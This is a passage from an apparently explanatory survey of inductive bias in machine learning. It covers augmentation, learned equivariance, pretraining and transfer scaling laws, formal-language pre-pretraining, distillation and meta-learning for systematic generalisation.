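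Limited capacity can also make a single network break a symmetry, even with unlimited symmetric data and perfect training. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (Chlon and Chlon, 2026) gives the example of an attention head that has to compute the cosine of the angle between two directions in space, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃, which takes three products. A head limited to two products can compute x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, which ignores one axis, but if it must be rotation-invariant, it can output only a constant. For random directions, the mean squared error is 1/9 when the head ignores an axis and 1/3 when it outputs the best constant, so the best two-product head breaks the symmetry. Every rotated copy of that head is equally good, and averaging the copies restores the symmetry but requires all three products. In a larger version of this task, trained heads were symmetric at sizes 1, 4, 9 and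 16, as predicted, and broke the symmetry at the sizes in between.

### How many examples augmentation is worth

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, converted the benefit of augmentation into an equivalent number of extra examples. They trained ResNet-18 networks on subsets of CINIC-10, a larger counterpart of CIFAR-10 with about 200,000 images, and fitted power laws to the accuracy with and without augmentation. If these curves are f_aug and f_ref, augmentation of x examples is worth

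f_ref⁻¹(f_aug(x)) − x

extra examples. In other words, they worked out how many examples a network without augmentation would need for the same accuracy, then subtracted the number it already had.

The number of extra images an augmentation is worth depends strongly on the size of the dataset. TrivialAug, which combines flips and crops with one of 14 randomly chosen changes to geometry or colour, was worth about 100,000 extra images to a network trained on 50,000. Its value fell quickly as the dataset grew. Horizontal flips were worth less on small datasets but kept helping up to about 350,000 images, an estimate extrapolated beyond the size of the full dataset.

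TrivialAug produces varied images, but many look unlike the originals. When Geiping and colleagues replaced each training image with a single altered version, accuracy on ordinary test images fell. When they used several altered versions of each image, the benefit of the variety outweighed the harm from the mismatch. Such augmentation helps mainly when data are scarce, as does a slightly wrong built-in symmetry.

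The same mismatch can help when the test images differ from the training images. On CIFAR-10-C, whose images have noise, blur and other corruptions, the stronger augmentations helped more than almost any number of additional clean photographs. Clean photographs do little to prepare a network for corrupted ones, so without augmentation its accuracy levels off too low to match.

Augmentation can help even when the augmented images match neither the training nor the test distribution. In one experiment, each of ten classes consisted of rotations of a single photograph, and the networks had to recognise the photographs at new angles. Flips improved accuracy and crops improved it a great deal, even though no rotation can produce a mirrored or cropped image. Geiping and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to randomness, though the evidence for this explanation is correlational. Augmentation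 keeps the training steps varied late in training, and small changes to the final weights raise the loss less than they would without augmentation.

It would explain another of their results, though. Networks trained with random flips outperformed three kinds of network with built-in flip invariance on small and medium datasets, but the invariant networks caught up as the data grew. Gerhartz and colleagues saw a similar pattern on molecules.

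### Measuring learned symmetry

Accuracy alone does not reveal how well a network has learned a symmetry. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how much a tiny transformation disturbs the output. For rotations, they rotate the input by an angle t, run the network, rotate the output back if it should turn with the input, and calculate how fast the result changes at t = 0:

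d/dt [gₜ⁻¹ f(gₜx)].

This Lie derivative is zero if the network is equivariant. Its mean square over many inputs is called the local equivariance error. The chain rule splits the derivative into a contribution from each layer.

Gruver and colleagues applied the measure to 410 image classifiers. More accurate networks tended to have smaller equivariance errors, and at equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant under small shifts than transformers or mixers. Convolution is exactly equivariant only for shifts by whole pixels, while the measure also covers shifts by a fraction of a pixel. These fractional shifts can break equivariance when an image contains detail too fine for its grid. For example, a wave with seven cycles looks the same as a wave with one cycle when sampled at eight points, and as the real wave moves right, the apparent one moves left. This effect, called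 aliasing, occurs when a layer shrinks an image without first removing detail too fine for the smaller grid. Activation functions such as ReLU also cause it by adding fine detail.

An architectural fix for aliasing reduced the error of one convolutional network, but larger models, more data and better training methods had larger effects. All types of network were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on medical images.

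Large-scale pretraining can also make up for much of a missing symmetry. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on randomly rotated handwritten digits. Its test error was 1.14%, compared with 2.28% for Cohen and Welling's p4 network and 0.68% for the best network with built-in rotational symmetry.

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, compare a network layer's activity for an image with its activity for a transformed copy. For each version, they find the main spatial patterns of activity. They then search for pairs of patterns, one from each version, whose strengths rise and fall together across images and channels. The equivariance score is the average correlation of these pairs. The invariance score also requires the two patterns in a pair to look alike, so it drops if the information is preserved but moves elsewhere.

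They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. In the deeper layers, the equivariance score was about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without. In the deepest layer, the invariance score was 0.41 with augmentation and 0.28 without. Augmentation thus made the features more stable without destroying information about position. However, a high equivariance score shows only that a linear map can recover the original activity, whereas strict equivariance also specifies how the activity must change.

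### How quickly networks learn 3D rotations

Shen and colleagues used their split of the loss to track three networks during training. EScAIP predicts forces on atoms, Proteína generates protein structures, and VoxMol removes noise from 3D images of molecules. Within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, the share of the test loss due to imperfect symmetry fell to about 2% or less. The number of steps hardly depended on the amount of training data. For Proteína, this share reached its low point 4% of the way through the first pass over 225,000 proteins, and in about the 53rd pass when the network trained on only 200.

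The symmetry is easier to learn than the task. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others, and the ratio of steepest to gentlest curvature was 10 to 1,000 times smaller for the symmetry part of the loss than for the rest.

Symmetry error did not always remain a small share of the loss. VoxMol's share rose to between 5% and 10% after 50,000 steps, because the rest of the loss kept falling while the symmetry part levelled off. After a million training steps, Proteína's share was still about 6% at one stage of the generation process. When EScAIP had only 500 or 5,000 training molecules, the symmetry error itself kept growing late in training.

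EScAIP, which had the lowest share at 0.1%, is also the weakest evidence that networks learn rotations from scratch. Its internal features are rotation-invariant by design, and only the last layer breaks the symmetry, because it has separate weights for the x, y and z components of a force. To become equivariant, the network only has to make these three sets of weights equal. Proteína and VoxMol do not have invariant features built in. In VoxMol, the internal activity did not become equivariant even though the output nearly did.

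The share shows how much averaging over rotations would help a particular network. Shen and colleagues suggest that it indicates how much a network loses by not having the symmetry built in, but a network with built-in symmetry may also differ in how well it learns the rest of the task. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments, averaging barely improved the unconstrained network, yet eSEN had a much steeper scaling curve.

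### When augmentation discards useful information

If augmentation turns a 6 upside down, the picture looks like a 9 but still has the label 6. Orientation normally distinguishes the two digits, and this augmentation removes that clue. In many other datasets, objects usually appear in one orientation, such as mugs standing upright. That regularity can help a network recognise them, even if turning an object never changes its label.

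Lawrence and colleagues devised a simple test for preferred orientations in a dataset. They randomly rotate half of the examples and train a small network to distinguish them from the originals. An accuracy of 50% means the network found no preferred orientation. Accuracy was 93.9% on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D objects, and 98.3% on the molecules in QM9. On handwritten digits, it was 86.9%. The maximum there is 87.5%, because the digits were rotated by random multiples of 90° and one in four of these rotations leaves the image unchanged.

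They then trained classifiers with and without augmentation and tested them on objects in their usual poses and in random ones.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy, usual poses | Accuracy, random poses |
|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, no augmentation | 78.1% | 16.9% |
| ModelNet40, random rotations | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Digits, no augmentation | 98.8% | 40.7% |
| Digits, random quarter turns | 97.6% | 97.6% |

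On ModelNet40, augmentation lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points if objects always appear in their usual poses and raises it by 45 if they do not, so whether to use it depends on where the network will be used.

Augmentation can help even when the data have a preferred orientation. On QM7b, another set of molecules with preferred orientations, random rotations roughly halved the error in predicting the dipole moment, even for test molecules in their original orientations. The effect of augmentation seems to depend on whether the orientation helps to predict the answer. When Lawrence and colleagues turned every molecule so that its dipole moment lay along one axis, a network without augmentation beat an equivariant one. They also tried to predict the answer from each input's estimated orientation alone, which worked better than chance on ModelNet40 but gave almost no advantage on QM9.

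That explains why augmentation does little harm on molecules, but not why it helps. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that small fragments appear in many orientations even when whole molecules do not. Their test for preferred orientations scored only 65.9% on fragments of QM9 molecules. Learning to recognise a fragment in every orientation could therefore help even when the molecules are all aligned the same way, though the experiment does not establish that this is why augmentation helps.

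### The costs of augmentation and built-in symmetry

Augmentation adds little computation to a training step, because the network still processes one version of each example. However, the network needs extra steps to learn the symmetry, such as the thousands of passes over the data in Brehmer and colleagues' study. Networks with built-in 3D rotational symmetry do not need these extra steps, but Shen and colleagues cite reports that they run 10 to 100 times slower, partly because their code is less optimised.

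A network trained with augmentation runs only once per input, but its symmetry is not guaranteed. Orbit averaging can restore exact symmetry for a finite group, but it requires one run per transformation. For 3D rotations, Shen and colleagues found that five to ten random rotations gave a stable estimate of the average. An ensemble requires training and running many networks.

Some symmetries are very easy to build in. Leaving out the position codes gives a transformer permutation symmetry. If the output is a single number that does not change under rotation, such as an energy, a network can use distances between atoms, which are quick to compute. Shen and colleagues therefore see little dispute about built-in symmetry in these cases. The choice is harder when the output must rotate with the input, as forces do, because the specialised layers that ensure this are slow and an ordinary network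 learns the symmetry quickly.

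## Pretraining, synthetic data and distillation as sources of bias

Data augmentation makes new examples from the task's own data, while pretraining uses data from elsewhere. The network first trains on another dataset, often a very large one, and then on the task of interest, a stage called fine-tuning. Pretraining can improve performance greatly, as it did for Bachmann and colleagues' plain networks on CIFAR-10.

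### How earlier training becomes a preference

Pretraining biases a network through its starting weights. This is a soft constraint, because fine-tuning can in principle still reach any function the architecture allows. But the pretrained network already computes useful features, such as edges and textures, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found that separately fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network end up close together, in the same valley of the loss. Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, found that the weights stay near their pretrained values when the new data resemble the old. Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned on images cut into blocks and shuffled, and showed that part of the benefit of pretraining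 comes from low-level statistics of the data rather than from reused features.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derive the preference exactly for a diagonal linear network. This simple model predicts with a weighted sum of input features, and builds each coefficient β from products of first-layer and second-layer weights. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained first layer and a reset second layer. If many sets of coefficients fit the new examples, training ends at the set with the lowest total penalty, even though the loss contains no penalty. For small coefficients, the penalty on each feature is about

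β² / 2s, where s = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + γ².

Here b is the feature's coefficient after pretraining, c is the overall scale of the weights at the start of pretraining, λ compares the scales of the two layers, and γ is the size of the reset weights. If c = 0.1 and λ = γ = 0, a feature unused in the first task (b = 0) has s = 0.4, while one with b = 1 has s = 2.21. The penalty for reusing the second feature is therefore about 5.5 times smaller.

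If c or γ is large, s is nearly the same for every feature and pretraining hardly matters. Settings that make the network depend more on old features tend to make it worse at learning new ones. A compromise is to start pretraining with smaller weights in the first layer than in the second. The network can then reuse old features and still drop some, which helps when the new task depends on only part of them. Anguita and colleagues found that the same settings affected generalisation in ResNets and transformers.

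### Pretraining as a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior says how plausible each set of weights w is before the data arrive, and a posterior says how plausible it is afterwards. The posterior from a first dataset D₁ can serve as the prior for a second, D₂. The best weights then minimise

−log p(D₂ | w) − log p(w | D₁).

If both datasets come from the same distribution, this is equivalent to learning from all the data at once.

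Ordinary fine-tuning only resembles this, because its loss lacks the second term. The starting weights still affect the result because a large network's loss has many minima and training tends to stop at a nearby one. In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) added the missing term. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet without labels and fitted a bell curve to the weights, with its width in each direction showing how freely the weights can vary. Moving the weights along the curve's five widest directions raised the test error on CIFAR-10 much less than moving them in random directions. A prior with this shape also gave consistently better accuracy on CIFAR-100 than one with the same centre and equal width in all directions.

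The analogy also fails when the two tasks differ, because certainty about the first doesn't justify certainty about the second. Suppose the first task puts a weight at 2 ± 0.1, and a few examples of the second suggest 3 ± 0.5. Bayes' rule gives 2.04, so the new examples barely change the estimate. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues widen the prior by a factor chosen on held-out examples. Widening it to 2 ± 1 here would give 2.8. In their tests, a prior that was too narrow did much more harm than one that was too wide.

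### How much data pretraining is worth

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the value of pretraining in units of data. They trained transformers of many sizes to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on 24 billion characters of English text. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the extra Python that a network of the same size would need, training from scratch, to match the pretrained one. When Python was scarce, it followed

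D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β,

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of weights, leaving out the embeddings.

For pretraining on text, the fitted constants are k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. For a network with N = 40 million weights and D_F = 300,000 characters of Python, D_T = kD_F^αN^β ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 140 million characters. Pretraining therefore multiplies the effective data by about 475. Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of about 1,000 directly from their learning curves for this case, so the formula can be off by a factor of two.

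Because α is small, the multiplier falls quickly as data accumulate. With ten times as much Python, D_T grows only 1.5-fold and the multiplier drops from 475 to about 72. Pretraining thus greatly lowers the learning curve but also flattens it. Larger networks gain more from pretraining. Ten times as many weights raise D_T 2.4-fold, about as much as a hundred times as much Python would.

When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000, α fell to 0.096 and β did not change. In the example, D_T would be nearly four times as large. The researchers had expected the code to help more, and concluded that data from the target distribution are far better when available.

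Later studies add the amount of pretraining data to the formula. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses the form

loss = (T + G) · f^(−β) + E,

where f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is a floor. T shrinks towards zero as pretraining grows, but the transfer gap G remains, so unlimited pretraining on the wrong distribution still leaves something for fine-tuning to do. Here pretraining changes only the coefficient of the learning curve, whereas the law of Hernandez and colleagues also implies a flatter slope. In image tasks, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the amount of pretraining data mattered most, then model size, and the amount of fine-tuning data least.

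Pretraining data can also change how a network should scale with computation. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) studied networks that classify simulated sprays of particles from collisions. Without pretraining, the best model size grew as computation to the power 0.517. Pretraining on the most common type of spray left the exponent almost unchanged, at 0.526, but adding sprays from hypothetical heavy particles lowered it to 0.224. With a hundred times more computation, the best network would then be about three times larger instead of 11 times, and the rest of the computation would go into training on more data.

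Transfer between two kinds of data can be stronger in one direction than the other. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) measured how much each kind of scan helps with the others and used the results to divide a fixed pretraining budget among them. With a budget of 50,000, the average loss was 0.045, compared with 0.080 when the same method ignored transfer between kinds.

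### When pretraining stops helping

Pretraining helps little once the task supplies enough data. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained convolutional networks to find objects in COCO photographs, starting either from random weights or from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 for finding the objects and placing boxes around them accurately.

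| COCO training images | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

After 180,000 steps on the full dataset, the networks without pretraining scored 36.8, compared with 40.3 for the pretrained networks, and they caught up only after about 500,000 steps. This extra training took roughly as much computation as the pretraining it replaced. The networks without pretraining were slightly better at placing boxes precisely, a skill that training on ImageNet's labels does not teach.

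With 1,000 images, the network without pretraining fitted its training set as well as the pretrained one, so its low score reflects a missing bias rather than a failure to train. Tuning its settings raised the score only to 5.4. The network without pretraining also scored lower on PASCAL VOC, at 77.6 against 82.7, despite having about 15,000 training images. Those images show about two objects each, compared with seven in COCO, so the number of images alone does not determine when pretraining becomes unnecessary.

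He and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, which already have a bias suited to images. *Rethinking Training from Scratch for Object Detection* (2021) notes that transformers, which were then starting to replace convolutional networks in object detectors, still relied on pretraining, some of it on a larger version of ImageNet. A network with a weaker built-in bias may well need more labelled images to do without pretraining.

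Pretraining can also do harm. In the Python experiments, networks with about a million weights did better when trained from scratch once they had over 100 million characters of training data. Pretrained networks never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a network of their size could use. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and compare the pretrained weights to a bad starting point. However, they did not tune the training settings for fine-tuning, and say that doing so might solve the problem.

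In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reported a different kind of harm, in which longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, a billion-weight language model, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but scored 2 to 3% worse afterwards on several benchmarks. In experiments with much smaller models, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage the longer the model had pretrained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Smaller changes to the weights do less damage but also limit how much the model learns of the new task. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, and it is unknown whether longer pretraining would cause one.

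### Training first on formal languages

If pretraining supplies a bias, the data may not need to relate to the task's subject. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained language models on strings of brackets, a stage they call pre-pretraining, before training them on English. Their best language, k-Shuffle Dyck, has many types of bracket. Every bracket that opens must close later, but pairs may cross, as in ( [ ) ]. They expected it to work because it has nested dependencies, as sentences do, and because theory suggests transformers can learn its rule in a way that extends to longer strings.

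They first tested four languages as a warm-up for a model with 160 million weights, which then trained on 665 million tokens of web text. Crossing brackets gave the lowest loss on the text, and strictly nested brackets came second. Both beat an equally long warm-up on ordinary text. Strings that repeat themselves, such as 123123, did not help, and random strings were worse than no warm-up. Too much warm-up on a helpful language also did harm, and the best amount of crossing brackets was about 30 million tokens.

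When bracket strings were added to its training data, a model with a billion weights needed 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, to reach the same loss as it reached with 1.63 billion tokens without them, a reduction of 33%. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text. Imitation strings with the same frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples as the real ones helped less, so the gain depends on the bracket rule itself.

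Hu and colleagues tested whether the model reuses what it learned from brackets. They identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets, trained the whole model on English, and then switched off the other half. With only the bracket heads left, the model predicted English and judged grammar better than with a random half, and better than with only the heads that were not needed for brackets. It still did worse than the full model, so it also uses other heads for English.

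### Retrieval or grammar

Hu and colleagues concluded that training on brackets teaches models a bias towards the structure of language. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) confirmed the gain at larger scale but disputed this explanation. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens. A model with 3 billion weights that was trained first on brackets averaged 62.3 over ten benchmarks after 63 billion tokens, while one trained without brackets averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. With 7 billion weights, the average gain was smaller, at 0.6 points, but it was positive every time it was measured.

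They also compared four warm-up tasks on models with 3 billion weights. The retrieval test measures how well a model predicts a list of nouns that appeared earlier in the text.

| Warm-up task | Benchmark average | Grammar test | Retrieval loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers that identify pairs | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automaton (a grid that changes by a fixed rule) | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
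| Removing duplicates from a list | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

The automaton helps as much as the brackets, even though it has no grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that the three useful tasks all require the model to find a specific earlier position, whereas removing duplicates only requires it to track which tokens have appeared.

The table alone is not enough to choose between the two explanations, because the grammar and retrieval scores both rise and fall with the benchmark scores. A comparison of 12 combinations of model size and text mixture gives stronger evidence against a grammatical bias. Brackets improved retrieval in all 12, and the gain exceeded the variation between checkpoints in seven of them, while only one grammar gain exceeded that variation.

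Retrieval does not fully explain the benchmark gain either. In the longest run on web text, the gain was largest at the end, at 1.6 points. At that point, retrieval was slightly worse than without brackets, and the grammar score was 15.5 points lower. The gain fell to 0.2 points when the main training data contained only code and mathematics.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested data generated by simple algorithms, including sorting lists, merging them and removing duplicates. The data from removing duplicates worked well. Adding procedural data as 0.1 to 0.3% of the training tokens improved models of up to 1.3 billion weights. Models that started with procedural data reached the same loss with 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the usual code or 86% of the usual mathematics problems.

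The amount of data may explain the disagreement. Yamaguchi and colleagues warmed up their models for 500 steps of about two million tokens, which is 5% of their standard budget. In the earlier bracket experiments, too much formal data was harmful. Jiang and colleagues also used much shorter sequences and computed the loss only on the answers. Nobody has yet tested which difference matters.

Jiang and colleagues found that training small transformers on nested brackets raised their accuracy at finding one item in a long list from 10% to 98%. Shuffling the tokens within the procedural warm-up sequences removed their benefits, and shuffling the learned weights within each layer removed most of them, so starting with weights of the right size is not enough. Keeping only some of the pretrained layers sometimes worked better than keeping them all. The attention layers accounted for most of the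 benefit on plain code, while the layers between them, which process each token separately, accounted for most of it on natural language.

### Teaching one network's bias to another

Distillation trains one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A teacher might give an untidy handwritten 7 a 90% chance of being a 7 and a 9% chance of being a 1. The student learns to reproduce these probabilities. They contain more information than the label about which images the teacher treats as similar.

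Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether a student network also picks up its teacher's inductive bias. They trained networks on ordinary handwritten digits and tested them on shifted and rescaled digits, which convolutional networks handle much better than fully connected networks.

| Network | Ordinary digits | Rescaled | Shifted |
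|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Plain | 98.5% | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| Plain, plain teacher | 98.5% | 83.9% | 39.5% |
| Plain, convolutional teacher | 98.8% | 90.4% | 51.0% |

The convolutional teacher closed about two thirds of the gap on rescaled digits but less than a quarter on shifted ones. A plain teacher helped much less, so most of the improvement comes from the teacher's architecture and not from distillation itself. The student's internal activity also became more like the teacher's, although the student had learned only from the teacher's outputs.

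A second experiment used sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are", where the verb must agree with "keys" and not with the nearer noun. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, chose the right verb form 97.7% of the time and transformers 95.4%. Training the transformer on an LSTM's outputs raised its accuracy to 96.0%. With the same training, a transformer that reads from left to right and reuses the same layer, as an LSTM does, rose from 96.9% to 97.5%, almost matching its teacher. In both experiments, the teacher's outputs transferred only part of its bias, and the student that came closest to the teacher had an architecture that already shared some of that bias.

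Distillation also helped vision transformers learn from ImageNet alone. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DeiT, gave the transformer an extra token whose output is trained to match the teacher's answer, while the usual token's output is trained to match the true label. A transformer teacher as accurate as DeiT raised DeiT's accuracy only from 81.8% to 81.9%, but a convolutional teacher with an accuracy of 80.0% raised it to 82.7%.

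Touvron and colleagues think the student probably inherited some of the convolutional bias. The result would also fit a simpler explanation, that a teacher of a different type makes different mistakes and so can correct more of the student's. Copying the teacher's full probabilities gave no gain here, but copying only its top choice raised accuracy to 83.0% with the best convolutional teacher. This may be because the teacher labels the cropped image that the student receives, which may no longer contain the object named in the original label.

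## Learning a bias from many related tasks

Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks with the aim of making it learn quickly. Each task updates the network so that it needs fewer examples to learn the next task of the same kind. Pretraining, by contrast, chooses starting weights that work well on one dataset, and any benefit to later tasks is a by-product.

### Learning the starting weights

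In the most common form, each round of meta-training has four steps:

1. Sample a task, such as telling apart 20 unfamiliar characters.
2. Copy the network's starting weights and train the copy on a few examples of the task.
3. Measure the copy's error on other examples of the same task.
4. Discard the copy and change the original starting weights in the direction that would have reduced this error.

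A method known as MAML learns only the starting weights. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-SGD*, also learn how far and in which direction each weight should move during the second step. Their method looks for the θ and α that minimise

E[L_test(θ′)], where θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L_train(θ).

Here θ is the list of starting weights and θ′ is the list after adaptation. L_train is the error on the examples used for adaptation, and its gradient ∇L_train(θ) measures how that error changes with a small change in each weight. The list α contains a step size, possibly negative, for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. L_test is the error on the task's other examples, and E averages it over tasks τ drawn from a distribution p(τ).

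Suppose each task is to learn a straight line, wx + b, and all the lines have slope 3 but different heights. The best starting value for w is 3, with a step size of zero so that w never changes. With squared error, the best step size for b is 0.5, because one step on a single example gives exactly the right line. Without the slope built in, a learner would need two examples. The starting weights thus store what the tasks have in common, while the step sizes store what can vary. A step size of zero is a hard constraint, so this learner could never fit a later task whose line had slope 5.

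### Linguistic rules from 100 examples

In *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*, McCoy, Grant and colleagues (2020) used MAML to give a network a bias towards certain rules of syllable structure. In each artificial language, the network had to turn a string of sounds into syllables. One language adds a vowel wherever a syllable would end in a consonant, so "un" becomes "u.ne", while another might delete the consonant. The languages share four constraints, such as "no syllable should end with a consonant" and "no sounds should be deleted", but differ in which constraint takes priority and in which sounds they use.

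The network was an LSTM meta-trained on 20,000 languages. After 100 examples of a new language, it got 98.8% of outputs exactly right, compared with 6.5% for the same network with random starting weights. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of examples needed without meta-learning at roughly 20,000.

This saving relied on a meta-training set of four million examples, with 100 for adaptation and 100 for testing in each language. A computer can easily generate artificial languages, but the method is less worthwhile if related tasks are scarce or there is only one new task to learn.

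McCoy and colleagues also tested which biases the network had acquired. The meta-trained network needed 97 times fewer examples to learn languages with a consistent order of priorities than languages without one, compared with 3.6 times fewer for the randomly initialised network. It also did well on words made entirely of sounds missing from a language's training examples, because each sound had stayed a consonant or a vowel throughout meta-training. The bias is soft, since the network could still learn languages that broke the shared constraints, though it needed more examples.

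The network had trouble generalising to longer strings. It did well on strings of five sounds after examples with at most four, but meta-training had included strings of that length. Its accuracy was 59% on strings of six sounds, which meta-training had not included.

### Distilling a Bayesian prior

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, turned this approach into a general method. The designer writes the desired bias as a Bayesian prior, samples tasks from it and meta-trains a network on them. Their prior covers formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as the set containing AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. It builds rules from a few basic operations and gives higher probability to rules that use fewer of them. The prior therefore favours simple rules, and the designer's choice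 of operations determines which rules count as simple.

A meta-trained LSTM was tested on 56 formal languages that it had not seen in meta-training. It learned from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian learner with an explicit prior, while a standard LSTM needed about ten times as many as the Bayesian learner. The meta-trained LSTM took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took up to seven days. This speed allowed it to train on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children, which was too much for the Bayesian learner. After this training, it handled recursion, such as phrases nested within phrases, better than a standard network.

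*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) denies that the network acquired a prior. As in ordinary fine-tuning, the loss contains no term for a prior, so the starting weights only determine where training begins. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes over the examples. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the training error kept falling but the test error rose, most clearly in languages where few test strings had appeared in training.

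They also object that the original score covered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. In one language, every string consists of n As followed by n Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with n up to 16, the network scored perfectly on the original measure but predicted the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38. The Bayesian learner had found the rule itself, which works for any n.

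Their own figures also show that much of the result came from the starting weights. After training on only ten strings, with n no higher than 4, the network was correct up to n = 51, which it could hardly have learned from those strings alone. This fits the explanation in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) that meta-learning gives a network useful mechanisms, such as counters, instead of a preference for simplicity. Such a mechanism is still an inductive bias, but further training can erode it and it may work only over a limited range.

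### New combinations of known parts

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks cannot explain why anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reported that meta-learning meets this challenge.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) distinguishes learning the starting weights from a second form of meta-learning, in which the weights stay fixed during a new task. The network receives the task's examples and the question together as one long input. Meta-training adjusts the weights beforehand so that the network can work out the answer from those examples.

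Each task has its own small language of made-up words that translate into colours. In one of them, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Other words act on their neighbours. "Wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, and "dax kiki lug" means blue, red, because "kiki" swaps the parts before and after it. From such examples, the network has to work out that "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green.

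Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with 1.4 million weights on 100,000 of these tasks. On a new language, people gave the correct answer 80.7% of the time. The best of ten trained networks was right 82.4% of the time when it sampled its answers, and always right when it gave its most probable answer. This network also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, but Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in the training answers.

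The method also worked on SCAN, a benchmark of simple commands. When the training data showed the command "jump" only by itself, an ordinary transformer failed on 99% of longer commands containing it, while the meta-trained one failed on 0.2%. But the method failed completely on the SCAN test with longer outputs and on another benchmark's tests with new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni concluded that it works only if new tasks resemble those in meta-training.

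Several later papers, starting with *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), argue that the network did not learn to apply rules systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that it could learn a word meaning "repeat twice" or "repeat eight times" but not "repeat once" or "repeat nine times". Rules in meta-training had always produced two to eight colours. When they trained a new network without rules of length four, it could not reliably learn "repeat four times" either, although it had practised with shorter and longer rules.

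Irrelevant details also affected the network's accuracy. In one type of question, it was 62% if the newly introduced word meant green and 16% if it meant yellow. Changing the order of the examples changed these figures too.

Lake and Baroni's own conclusion predicts the failure with nine repetitions. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) report a failure that is more damaging because it involves only familiar lengths and kinds of rule. They gave a retrained copy of the network examples of two rules, one that reverses its inputs and one that keeps their order. They asked questions that required the first rule, then the second, then the first again. When they posed the inner and outer parts as separate questions, the network got both right 98.8% of the time, yet it never answered the full question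 correctly. Most of its answers matched the result of applying the first rule alone.

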